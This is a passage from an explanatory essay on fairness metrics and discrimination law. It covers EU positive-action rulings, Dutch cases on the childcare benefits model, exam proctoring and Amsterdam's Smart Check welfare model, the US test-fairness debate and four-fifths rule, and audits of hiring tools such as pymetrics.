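| Badeck (2000) | Minimum percentages for women, based on their share of graduates, with an individual assessment of every candidate | Lawful |
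| Abrahamsson (2000) | A sufficiently qualified woman gets the job over a better-qualified man | Unlawful |

In Kalanke, the Court objected to giving women "absolute and unconditional priority". Under the Court's rulings, an employer may prefer a candidate of the underrepresented sex only if the candidates are equally qualified and someone has assessed each of them individually.

Separate thresholds usually fail both conditions. Suppose an employer hires men who score above 0.70 and women who score above 0.60. A woman with 0.62 gets a job, while a man with 0.68 does not. If the score measures qualifications, this rule resembles the one in Abrahamsson, and because the thresholds apply automatically, it also resembles the one in Kalanke. More complicated methods have the same problem, because when base rates differ, any method that enforces demographic parity or equalized odds has to treat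 people with similar scores differently. *The Neutrality Fallacy* calls the result a "hidden" quota.

The paper sketches a version that might be lawful, in which the employer treats candidates whose scores differ by at most 0.05 as equally qualified, prefers those from the underrepresented group, and lets a person make exceptions. A woman with 0.90 could then get the job over a man with 0.92, but a woman with 0.62 could not get it over a man with 0.68. Whoever picks 0.05 decides who counts as equally qualified, much as the designer of a similarity function does in individual fairness. Judges may find it harder to see that this is a choice when it is expressed as a number.

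This case law poses a problem for Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's view that the purpose of EU law favors "bias transforming" metrics such as demographic parity. The law may aim at substantive equality, but a company that pursues it by enforcing such a metric could lose a discrimination case brought by a man. A company can still use these metrics to find gaps that need an explanation, then close them through measures the Court has treated more leniently, such as advertising jobs more widely or training people.

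### When a correction is not a preference

The comparison with quotas depends on the scores measuring qualifications correctly. *The Neutrality Fallacy* argues that people who describe fairness measures as positive action often take the data, the model or the decision rule to be neutral when it is not. If recruiters underrated women, a model trained on their decisions scores women too low, and correcting it removes an undeserved advantage for men. The paper concludes that such corrections avoid discrimination and that courts should not judge them by the strict rules for quotas. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights reasoned similarly when the dating app Breeze asked whether it was allowed to adjust its algorithm to recommend dark-skinned and non-Dutch users as often as others. The institute replied that this would not be preferential treatment and that Breeze had to take measures.

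An accurate prediction of someone's job prospects doesn't determine how much support they should get. Austria's public employment service predicted jobseekers' chances of finding work, using a system it called objective, and gave less support both to people with good prospects and to people with the worst. Sweden uses similar predictions to give more support to those with the worst prospects. The same person, with the same score, could therefore get less support in Austria and more in Sweden, so neither country can justify its policy by its predictions alone.

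This argument is convincing, but its distinction between correcting a mistake and positive action is hard to apply. In one version of the Amazon example, 40 men and 30 women had the skills, and recruiters hired 40 men and only 20 women. A tool adjusted to recommend 40 women would add ten who have the skills, which corrects a mistake, and ten who don't. Recommending those last ten over better-qualified men would be positive action, and probably unlawful. The hiring records can't be used to tell the two groups apart. *The Neutrality Fallacy* acknowledges this and warns that enforcing demographic parity may overcorrect. It recommends collecting better measurements or using evidence from outside the data. For example, when a hospital uses past spending to predict medical need, that evidence could be research on whether a group has had worse access to health care.

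Later, the paper questions the distinction between avoiding discrimination and positive action. It argues that where the line falls depends on the chosen baseline, and that using the status quo as the baseline is another case of wrongly assuming neutrality. If so, the claim that a correction is "not positive action" also depends on a chosen baseline, in this case people's actual skills. A lawyer defending an adjusted model would do better to argue for that baseline openly.

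The paper also proposes replacing the duty not to discriminate with a duty to take active steps against discrimination. Developers would have to justify predicting an outcome associated with a protected characteristic, take gaps in accuracy between groups into account, and justify how they turn predictions into decisions. EU law already imposes one such duty by requiring employers to make reasonable accommodations for workers with disabilities. The proposal would force companies to state the assumptions that metrics leave implicit, but courts would still have to decide which justifications to accept.

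### The Court's unstated standard

The Court has answered "equal to what?" in many cases, but Weerts and colleagues find that it rarely explains how it reached its answer. It has no fixed threshold for a particular disadvantage, doesn't explicitly define what makes two people comparable, and uses statistics inconsistently. They therefore conclude that the emptiness of equality is a problem for the law as well as for metrics, and that a developer can't solve it by looking up what the law requires.

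Weerts and colleagues see signs of an underlying principle in YS v NK, a case about an Austrian law that reduced unusually large pensions. A retired man argued that the law indirectly discriminated against men, who received most of these pensions. Advocate General Juliane Kokott advised the Court that any greater effect on men would come from an existing inequality, because men still earned more and held more senior positions. The law did not make that inequality worse, so she thought it needed less justification. Weerts and colleagues infer that the law on indirect discrimination targets rules that reinforce inequality without justification, rather than every imbalance between groups.

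But this is the Advocate General's reasoning, and her opinions do not bind the Court. In its 2020 judgment, the Court said that EU law allowed the reductions even if they affected a considerably higher percentage of men, as long as objective factors unrelated to sex justified them. It left the Austrian court to check whether they did. The judgment is compatible with her principle but does not adopt it. Weerts and colleagues also mention that other scholars have criticized the Court for applying ideas of substantive equality inconsistently. The case therefore shows one good way to argue for a standard more clearly than it shows which standard the Court uses.

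If the Court did adopt Kokott's principle, a judge would consider which group was already worse off as well as the size of the gap. A lender whose approval rate was 18 percentage points lower for women than for men might then have to offer a stronger justification than one whose rate was 18 points lower for men. The usual group metrics would miss this difference because they count a gap the same whichever group is behind.

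One can reply that deciding case by case is a strength. Police work, insurance and pensions involve different goods and different reasons for treating people differently, so a single threshold would be too strict for some and too lenient for others. Companies could also design their systems to fall just short of it. Society's views change too, and a court can adjust to them more easily if it isn't bound by a formula. Weerts and colleagues accept much of this. They describe the law as dynamic and open-textured, and reject the idea that a developer could comply with it by reaching a particular value of a metric.

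This is a good defense of having no single threshold, but a court that judges each case on its facts should still say which facts mattered and why. In Kalliri, the Court explained why height was a poor test of fitness for police work, and other employers can apply that explanation to different requirements. In Seymour-Smith, it said little about why a gap of 8.5 points was too small, so an employer with a gap of 12 points learns almost nothing. Without such reasons, as Zuiderveen Borgesius complains, people have only an open-ended standard that is difficult to apply in practice.

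### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act, which counts hiring and credit-assessment tools as high-risk, relies partly on existing discrimination law for its rules on bias. Article 10 requires providers to look for biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or "lead to discrimination prohibited under Union law". Davenport's *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* also lists a duty to formulate assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". Under that duty, Amazon would have had to make one of its hidden assumptions explicit by saying whether its hiring records were supposed to measure ability or only past decisions.

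But the Act names no metric. It relies on the rest of EU law for the meaning of discrimination, and so on the Court's rulings, which often leave the standard implicit.

Providers must also monitor their systems after release, including for discriminatory results. To calculate any group metric, they need to know who belongs to which group. Data protection law places special restrictions on using information about ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. In *Co-designing for Compliance*, He, Baranowska and colleagues (2026) note that a hiring company can't easily rely on applicants' consent, because applicants may feel pressured to agree. They worked with a large European job platform to develop a system in which applicants give the data to an independent third party after learning the result of their application. The company then sees the fairness metrics but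 not the individual answers.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment that postponed the duties on high-risk systems, also changed the rules on sensitive data. The original Act let only providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias. A new Article 4a extends this permission to companies that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems. They may use the data only where strictly necessary and where other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access and delete the data afterward. The article explicitly creates no obligation for these newly included companies to look for bias.

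The duties on high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products. The stated reason for the delay was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A company that puts a hiring tool on the market before the new date may keep selling it without meeting the new requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says the EU has only given itself more time.

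The delayed standards may eventually specify metrics, and a provider that follows an officially recognized standard will be presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. That presumption does not extend to non-discrimination law, so a bank could meet every standard for examining its data and still have to explain in court why its model rejects more women than men.

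## Three Dutch cases: childcare benefits, exam software and welfare checks

Dutch institutions have had to judge three automated systems without an agreed fairness metric. One selected childcare benefit claims for checks, one looked for students' faces during online exams, and one was a city's attempt to build a fair model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate.

### Nationality as a risk factor

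The Dutch tax administration pays parents a benefit toward the cost of childcare, usually before anyone has checked the claim. In 2013 its benefits department began using a model to find applications that might contain errors. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, described the model in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (July 2020). The department trained the model on correct and incorrect applications. It compared new applications with these examples on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between a family's home and the childcare center, and gave each a score between 0 and 1. Each month, employees checked the 100 highest-scoring applications by hand, without knowing why the model had picked them. A check could delay the family's payment.

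One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Not having Dutch nationality raised the score, but not enough to produce a high score by itself. The department removed the indicator in October 2018 because it no longer helped predict errors.

The model was one part of a larger scandal. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over it in January 2021. That December, the authority fined the tax service €2.7 million. DutchNews' *Tax office fined €2.7m for discriminating against dual national families* (2021) described the fine as a penalty for discriminating against families with two nationalities, but the model counted anyone with a Dutch passport as Dutch. Dual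 nationals had other grounds for complaint, because the department had kept records of their second nationality without needing them and its fraud investigators asked for both nationalities when following up a tip.

An auditor using a group metric to detect unequal treatment could compare the shares of Dutch and non-Dutch applicants whom the model selected for a check, or the false positive rates, which here are the selection rates among applicants whose forms were correct. The authority instead proved that nationality counted by reading the model's scorecards, which list the points for each indicator. A gap in selection rates would not have proved this, because other indicators can produce a gap in a model that ignores nationality. The authority could also have proved it by changing only the nationality on an application and recomputing the score.

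Parents could do none of this, and Weerts and colleagues report that those who asked for their files received pages of blacked-out text. Even the authority had trouble at first. In July 2017, the tax administration told it that nationality was not a criterion for selecting applicants for extra checks, a statement the department's director withdrew in April 2019 as incorrect or incomplete.

### Why the authority looked for a justification

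A model that uses nationality as an input looks like direct discrimination, which EU law rarely allows anyone to justify. But the authority considered whether the department had a justification, so Weerts and colleagues read its analysis as one of indirect discrimination. They point to the authority's argument that nationality alone doesn't determine who may receive the benefit. Citizens of other EU countries can qualify by registering with a Dutch municipality, and citizens of non-EU countries can qualify with a valid residence permit.

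The authority proposed a different indicator that covers all of these people. Applicants would meet it if they had Dutch nationality, or an EU nationality and a municipal registration, or another nationality and a valid permit. Since this indicator would be more informative about entitlement and depend less on nationality, the department could not show that it needed the cruder one.

Another, simpler explanation for the authority's approach is that it took its test from human rights treaties and the Dutch constitution, not from the EU's non-discrimination directives. Under the treaties and the constitution, even an open distinction by nationality can be lawful if it has a reasonable and objective justification. The authority also found too little evidence that the department had in effect distinguished by race or ethnic origin, in which case the EU's directive on racial equality might have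 applied. It could therefore ask for a justification without pretending that nationality was a neutral criterion. Its assessment resembles a test for indirect discrimination mainly in the last step, the search for a less harmful alternative.

Suppose 1,000 applicants are not Dutch, and 960 of them meet the residence conditions. The department's indicator would have raised the scores of all 1,000, while the authority's would have raised only the scores of the 40 who don't meet the conditions. Those 40 are all foreigners, so the model might still select foreigners more often and fail demographic parity. The authority could accept that gap because the law makes lawful residence a condition of the benefit. In Baumann and colleagues' equation for group metrics, lawful residence is therefore an acceptable justifying factor J, but nationality is not. An auditor can compute the gap with either indicator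 but needs benefits law to choose between them.

The authority's argument has a gap, though, because the model was supposed to predict errors of every kind and the proposed indicator concerns only residence. If newcomers more often misreported their childcare hours because they struggled with a Dutch form, nationality could have predicted those errors and the residence indicator would have missed them. The department had the burden of making that case and didn't. Had it done so, the authority would have faced the question from Test-Achats, whether an accurate statistic about a group may count against a member of it. But the department also said that the nationality indicator stopped working because public information and a better application form had reduced the number of errors. That would have given the authority a good answer, that the department could deal with errors without treating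 foreigners as suspects.

The authority judged two investigations from 2014 more harshly. In one, tax inspectors had found false deductions for charitable gifts in the returns of 120 to 150 people and traced them to a Ghanaian institution in Amsterdam. The benefits department then pulled the records of all 6,047 Ghanaian nationals who had applied for childcare benefit, and found no clear link between nationality and abuse. Because this search singled out one nationality, the authority required "very weighty reasons" for it. It did not apply that stricter standard to the risk model, which disadvantaged every foreigner. That is hard to reconcile with the European human rights case law it cites, under which any difference in treatment based on nationality alone requires such reasons.

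### The student and the exam software

In 2022 a Dutch student complained to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights about the anti-cheating software her university used for online exams. The software had to find her face on camera and often failed, apparently because of her dark skin. According to Weerts and colleagues, the institute's interim ruling held that her difficulties, together with research showing that face recognition works less well for some groups, were enough to presume indirect race discrimination. The university then had to rebut that presumption.

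The best-known research of this kind is *Gender Shades* (2018), in which the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial systems that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The systems were wrong about up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Weerts and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to a shortage of darker-skinned women in the data used to develop such systems.

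Those figures soon went out of date. When Buolamwini and Deborah Raji repeated the test for a 2019 paper, *Actionable Auditing*, Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8% to 1.5%. But Amazon's system, which the first study had not covered, misclassified the gender of 31% of them. Accuracy therefore depends heavily on the product and its version. Guessing someone's gender is also a different task from finding a face. The older research was a good reason to ask the university how its own software performed, but no one could work out the answer from it.

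In October 2023 the institute ruled that the university had not discriminated against the student by using the software, because the university's evidence about her own exam sessions rebutted the presumption. The institute also faulted the university for how it handled her complaint.

The obvious metric is the share of students in each group whose faces the software fails to find. It avoids the conflict that divided ProPublica and Northpointe over COMPAS, because every student has a face, so the base rate is 100% in every group. If the software finds the faces of 98% of one group, its approval rate for that group is 98% and its false negative rate is 2%. Two groups therefore have equal approval rates exactly when they have equal error rates. Hardly anyone would argue that skin color justifies a higher failure rate. The emptiness claim is still true here, but it matters little because people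 already agree on what should be equal.

The metric also doesn't establish what happened to a particular student. Suppose the software fails in 2% of sessions with light-skinned students and 10% with dark-skinned students. If it would have failed in 2% of the dark-skinned students' sessions regardless of skin color, for instance because of bad lighting, about one in five of their failures has nothing to do with skin color. A dark-skinned student who couldn't log in would have good grounds for suspicion, but the university might still be able to show that her failure was one of those. So a presumption of discrimination based on research about groups is compatible with a final ruling that the student herself suffered none. That ruling also doesn't prove that the software worked equally well for everyone.

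A failure rate also does not measure how much each failure matters. A student who has to move a lamp for a minute and a student who misses the exam each count as one failure.

It is also unsettled whether EU law treats a product that works worse for one group as discrimination. Weerts and colleagues think the law probably can, and compare face recognition with cars tested only with male crash dummies, which leaves women at greater risk of injury. The EU's directive on racial equality covers education, but its directive on equal treatment of men and women in goods and services does not. So if exam software failed mostly for dark-skinned women, as the systems in *Gender Shades* did, a claimant might have to prove a disadvantage by race alone. Including dark-skinned men, for whom the software worked better, would make the gap look smaller.

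### The statistic Amsterdam chose

Amsterdam started work on its welfare model, Smart Check, in 2019, wanting to avoid another scandal. MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw published a joint investigation of the project in 2025. According to their account, republished by the Pulitzer Center, the city followed nearly all the usual advice on responsible AI. It consulted outside experts, tested for bias and disclosed the model to the reporters.

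Caseworkers in Amsterdam read each welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes. In more than half of these cases, the investigators find nothing wrong. Smart Check, a model the city trained on 3,400 past investigations, was supposed to take over the first screening and flag fewer people while finding more of the applications with errors. It used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefit claims, but not gender, nationality or age.

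The city then had to decide what would count as an unbiased model. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives four statistics for the first version of the model.

| Statistic | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged, among all applicants | 35% | 53% |
| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants | 14% | 18% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those who needed no investigation | 26% | 44% |
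| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 40% | 33% |

Foreigners fare worse in the first three rows, and Dutch people fare worse in the last. The city chose to equalize the second, which it called the false positive share, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. It rejected the last statistic, which it saw as more about the model's efficiency than about harm to vulnerable groups. In Baumann and colleagues' equation, Q is a wrongful investigation and there is no justifying factor.

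This choice is unusual and doesn't quite do what the city wanted. The false positive share equals the false positive rate (the third row) multiplied by the share of the group that needs no investigation. The figures imply that 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of foreigners needed none. Suppose the city cut the number of wrongly flagged foreigners until both groups' false positive shares were 14%. Among people whose applications were in order, foreigners would still have a 34% chance of being investigated, compared with 26% for Dutch applicants. This difference matters because only people whose applications are in order can be wrongly investigated.

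The same correction would lower the figure for foreigners in the last row from 33% to 28%, so the gap there would grow from 6 points to 12. Lighthouse Reports found that this gap did grow substantially after the city corrected the model. Its claim that improving fairness by one definition will always make it worse by another is too strong, because the impossibility results rule out full equality on several metrics at once but allow two gaps to shrink together. In this example, the gap in the first row would fall from 18 points to 14.

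### Who was wrongly flagged

The city tested the first model on applications from 2021 and 2022 and had experts review the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. It also tested its caseworkers, which few organizations do before they introduce a model. The model and the caseworkers were both biased, but in opposite directions.

| Stage | Who was more likely to be wrongly flagged |
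| --- | --- |
| Caseworkers | Women and Dutch nationals |
| First model | Men (by 14%), non-Dutch nationals (by 30%) and people with a non-Western nationality (almost twice as likely) |
| Corrected model, before the pilot | Men; almost no difference by nationality |
| Corrected model, in the pilot | Women (by 22%) and Dutch nationals |

To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applicants whose files had deserved an investigation, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. It did the opposite among applicants whose files had not deserved one. This weakened the link in the data between having a non-Western nationality and deserving an investigation, so the model was less likely to learn it.

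The city corrected only for nationality. The first model had wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and Lighthouse Reports found that this gap widened after the correction. The city had not checked for this. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still be unfair to migrant women, or to those in certain neighborhoods.

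The live pilot ran from June to August 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. The model flagged more people for investigation than caseworkers had, and was hardly better at identifying the applications that deserved one. This was probably partly because more than half of the training cases had deserved an investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. A threshold that suited the training data would then be too low for ordinary applicants. The city could have raised the threshold, but Lighthouse Reports found the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

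Some of the reversal may have been chance. If half of the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, a model that treated men and women the same would produce a gap as large as the observed one about 8% of the time. The labels were also unreliable, since the city admitted that deciding which applications deserved an investigation was partly subjective.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The project manager, Paul de Koning, had wanted about another year of testing, but conceded that the city could not say for certain that the model didn't discriminate. The city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for a review by the consulting firm Deloitte.

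### Whether to score people at all

In the fall of 2021, Amsterdam presented Smart Check to its Participation Council, a group of 15 welfare recipients and their advocates. In response to the council's criticism, the city dropped some variables, including age, but kept the basic plan. In March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should end it. It argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

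The council objected to how the system would treat every applicant, whatever their group, so its objection would stand even if every gap in the tables were zero. Until 2007, for example, Amsterdam made a home visit to every applicant. That policy satisfied demographic parity and gave every group the same false positive rate, 100%, but it was far more intrusive than a model that flags one applicant in ten.

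If the council is right that 3% of applications are fraudulent, and a tool flags 7%, at least four of every seven people it flags are innocent of fraud, however accurate and unbiased the tool is. Some of them may have made honest mistakes worth correcting. Whether correcting those mistakes justifies looking through their bank records depends on how much the city values the money and the applicants' privacy. Equalizing errors between groups doesn't help the city weigh one against the other.

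Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, points out that ending the pilot was also a decision, because it sent applicants back to caseworkers whom the city's own test had found to be biased. An objection to being screened therefore applies to the caseworkers too. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the council, accepts this and says the council had always called the existing system discriminatory. Her position is consistent, but it requires the city to change how it checks people in general, which rejecting one model doesn't do.

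Better procedures might not have persuaded the council. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* reports on research in which a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly raised benefit recipients' trust in AI welfare decisions and left their basic opposition unchanged. Recipients are the people harmed by a scoring system's mistakes, though their opposition doesn't prove that scoring is wrong. The city began consulting them about two years after it had started designing the system.

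De Zwart suggested that the city build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied for it. The city would still have to decide whom to compare, but being flagged would be an advantage, so the complaints would come from groups that the model missed.

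## Hiring tests in the United States and the dispute over disparate impact

Unlike Amsterdam, which had to pick its own statistic, American employers have had an official one since 1978. Under federal guidelines, they compare the rates at which a hiring procedure selects people of different races and sexes, and a rate below four fifths of the highest group's is a warning sign. By 1978, psychologists had already argued for a decade about what makes a test fair, and most had stopped looking for a formula. The guidelines serve a legal doctrine called disparate impact, under which a neutral practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects. The federal government has been trying to get rid of that doctrine since April 2025.

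### The test fairness debate of 1966 to 1976

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers from discriminating by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. People soon asked whether the tests that employers and colleges used broke the new law, and psychologists tried to answer with statistics. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces the debate and shows that several of today's group fairness metrics first appeared in it.

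T. Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service called a test biased if a single formula for predicting everyone's results was consistently too low or too high for one group. At three colleges, she found little evidence that the SAT was biased in this sense. Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that such comparisons treat the recorded outcome, such as college grades, as a perfect measure. He proposed selecting people from each group in proportion to the number who would succeed. In 1973, Nancy Cole proposed instead that people who would succeed should have the same chance of selection in every group. That year, Robert Linn also described, without endorsing it, the criterion that the people selected from each group should succeed at the same rate.

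Suppose the table from the lending example described a hiring test. In group A, 60 of 100 applicants would do the job well, and 56 of the 100 pass. In group B, 30 of 100 would do it well, and 38 of the 100 pass.

| Formula | What should be equal | Groups A and B | Nearest modern metric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cleary | Errors of a common prediction | Too low for A, too high for B | Calibration within groups |
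| Thorndike | People passed per person who would succeed | 0.93 and 1.27 | None |
| Cole | Share who pass, among those who would succeed | 80% and 80% | Equal opportunity |
| Linn | Share who would succeed, among those who pass | 86% and 63% | Predictive parity |
| Darlington's fourth | Scores unrelated to group | 56% and 38% pass | Demographic parity |

The test is unfair to group A by Cleary's and Thorndike's formulas, unfair to group B by the last formula, and fair to both groups by Cole's.

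That last formula comes from Richard Darlington, who in 1971 put the rival definitions into one notation so that he could compare them. Let r(group, score) be the correlation between group membership and test score, and likewise for the other pairs. His four definitions are:

1. r(group, score) = r(group, performance) / r(score, performance)
2. r(group, score) = r(group, performance)
3. r(group, score) = r(group, performance) × r(score, performance)
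4. r(group, score) = 0

Darlington's first definition is Cleary's, and his second is Thorndike's. The third corresponds to equalized odds if all the variables follow bell curves. If the correlation between group and performance is 0.2, and the correlation between score and performance is 0.5, then the correlation between group and score must be 0.4 under the first definition, 0.2 under the second, 0.1 under the third and 0 under the fourth. The first three agree only if the test predicts performance perfectly or the groups perform equally well. Darlington had therefore found much the same conflict 45 years before it divided the two sides over COMPAS.

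His notation also shows that, under Cleary's definition, the worse a test predicts performance, the more closely its scores have to follow group membership for the test to count as fair. If score and performance had a correlation of only 0.1, the required correlation between score and group membership would be 2. A correlation can't exceed 1, so no such test could count as fair.

### Petersen and Novick: state the utilities

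In 1976, the *Journal of Educational Measurement* devoted an issue to the subject, with a long lead article by Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick. They considered what we now call equalized odds, and predictive parity for both those who pass and those who fail, but recommended neither. One of their reasons, that equal error rates require equal base rates, was mistaken, since the hiring test above has equal error rates and unequal base rates.

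Petersen and Novick's other, better reason, as Hutchinson and Mitchell report it, was that parity formulas don't work in practice and can end up justifying the discrimination they are supposed to correct. Petersen and Novick wanted decision-makers to say how much they value each possible result and then choose the policy with the highest expected value, which could include the benefit to society of reducing disadvantage.

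Suppose an employer counts a successful hire as a gain of 1 and an unsuccessful one as a loss of 1. It should then hire anyone whose chance of success is above 50%. If it also decides that success by a member of a disadvantaged group is worth 1.5, the threshold for that group falls to 40%. The calculation doesn't show that 1.5 is the right number, but an employer who has to write the number down can be asked why it isn't 1.2 or 3, which doesn't happen if the employer simply adopts Thorndike's formula.

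Linn similarly argued the same year that "values are implicit in the models" and that people need to deal with them explicitly. Research on the formulas then almost stopped. In 2001, Cole concluded that three decades of work had produced no statistic that could settle whether a test was fair.

From 1981 the United States Employment Service ranked each test-taker only against members of the same ethnic group, a method known as race-norming. An employer who hired from the top of such a list would come close to demographic parity. Congress banned the practice in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. An employer who followed Petersen and Novick and made its values explicit by setting a separate threshold for each race would face the same legal objection.

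### Griggs and the four-fifths rule

The doctrine of disparate impact comes from the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power*. The company required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements kept out more Black than white applicants, and neither had much to do with how well people did the work. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. The Supreme Court held that good intentions did not make the requirements lawful, because Congress was concerned with "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation".

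Four federal agencies turned this into a procedure in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978. An investigator divides each group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, describe the usual standard for adverse impact as a ratio below 0.8 and a statistically significant difference.

For the hiring test above, the ratio is 38% divided by 56%, or 0.68. To check significance, the investigator divides the gap by its standard error, which uses the overall pass rate of 47%:

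z = (0.56 − 0.38) / √(0.47 × 0.53 × (1/100 + 1/100)) = 2.55

This is above the usual cutoff of 1.96, so the test shows adverse impact. If half as many people had applied and the rates had been the same, z would be 1.80, too low to show adverse impact.

In Baumann and colleagues' equation, the four-fifths rule takes selection as Q and has no justifying factor J, so it is demographic parity with some tolerance. The EU's Court of Justice has never set such a threshold. Researchers now use 0.8 outside employment too. For example, Narla (2026) applies it to law school and lending data in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, but notes that it is only a convention there and that American lending law does not adopt it.

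A low ratio doesn't by itself make the test unlawful, because it doesn't reflect the employer's reasons for using the test. Since 1991, Title VII has set out three steps for a disparate impact claim. The claimant must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If it succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact. As in the EU's Bilka ruling, the employer must supply the justifying factor. Here the employer could argue that people who can do the job have an 80% chance of passing, whichever group they belong to.

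Disputes over hiring tests usually depend most on whether the employer has evidence that the test is related to the job. In 2021, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, obtained a settlement for women whom a trucking company had rejected because of a test. Burrows (2026) writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the company had no such evidence, and that many of the women had already done similar work successfully.

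### New York City's audits

Under New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor calculate selection rates and impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. The employer must also publish a summary of the results. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could report a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

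For a 2024 study called *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had posted audit reports. The other 373 were not necessarily breaking the law, because employers have considerable discretion to decide whether it covers their tools, and an outsider can't tell whether an employer has no such tool or has decided that its tool doesn't count. An employer with a bad result also has an obvious motive to conclude that the law doesn't apply. The published ratios are therefore weak evidence about hiring tools in the city.

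Another weakness of the audits is that the city lets a vendor supply data from many employers, and Bommasani and colleagues note that the official example seems to merge all of it before calculating the ratios.

### A vendor that passed when its jobs were pooled

Bommasani and colleagues obtained data from pymetrics, a company whose software screens applicants using online games that measure traits such as processing speed, trust and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in a role from random people in pymetrics' database. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and recommends those above 0.5. The data cover about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

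With positions pooled, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest ratio, between the Black and white rates, is 0.90, so the vendor passes comfortably, as its own researchers had found earlier. Analyzing each position separately gives different results.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
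| --- | --- | --- |
| Ratio with all positions pooled | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions with enough data | 772 | 883 |
| Share of those with adverse impact | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to them | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Extra recommendations if rates had matched the top group's | 11,513 | 29,320 |

With so many tests, some would come out significant by chance, so the shares of positions are corrected for this. Without that correction, 17.6% of positions had adverse impact on Black applicants.

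Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, explained to Dunham (2026) how an average can hide gaps in individual jobs, in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*. A model might favor a group for warehouse jobs and disfavor it for finance jobs, and the opposite gaps would cancel out in the average. Canceling can't be the whole explanation for pymetrics, because after the correction only 0.5% of positions had adverse impact on white applicants. The average probably also hid large gaps in some jobs because many other jobs had small ones.

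Gaps emerge here when researchers compare applicants within positions, whereas the Berkeley gap shrank when Bickel and his colleagues compared men and women within departments. Neither level of comparison is mathematically more correct. Bommasani and colleagues choose the position because the federal guidelines apply the rule to each job, and because the rule is meant to identify when a single employer discriminates. Someone asking whether pymetrics reduces Black applicants' chances across the whole labor market would also have reason to look at the pooled figures.

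The study doesn't show that any employer broke the law. The researchers had no measure of how well applicants would have done the jobs, so they couldn't test whether the models were job-related, and they don't know whether a model with less disparate impact would have worked as well. About 60% of applicants didn't report their race. Many applicants lived outside the United States, where the four-fifths rule is only a benchmark. The findings do show that removing names and résumés isn't enough to prevent gaps between groups, because gaps appeared even though the models used only gameplay data and pymetrics says it tries to remove bias from each one.

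Another finding, unrelated to race, is that among people who applied to ten positions, the models rejected 4% for all ten. If each decision had been independent, at the average rejection rate of 41.8%, about 0.02% would have been rejected for all ten. This comparison is rough, because people who apply ten times may choose more selective jobs, but a more careful one in the study also found more complete rejections than would be expected by chance. In the field experiment at 108 large companies, where there was no single vendor, the number of complete rejections was about what would be expected by chance.

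Bommasani and colleagues then had pymetrics run 939 of the applicants through 495 models. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 models, but a person would have to apply to about 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. A vendor could satisfy the four-fifths rule for every job and still expose people to this higher risk, because the rule compares only groups.

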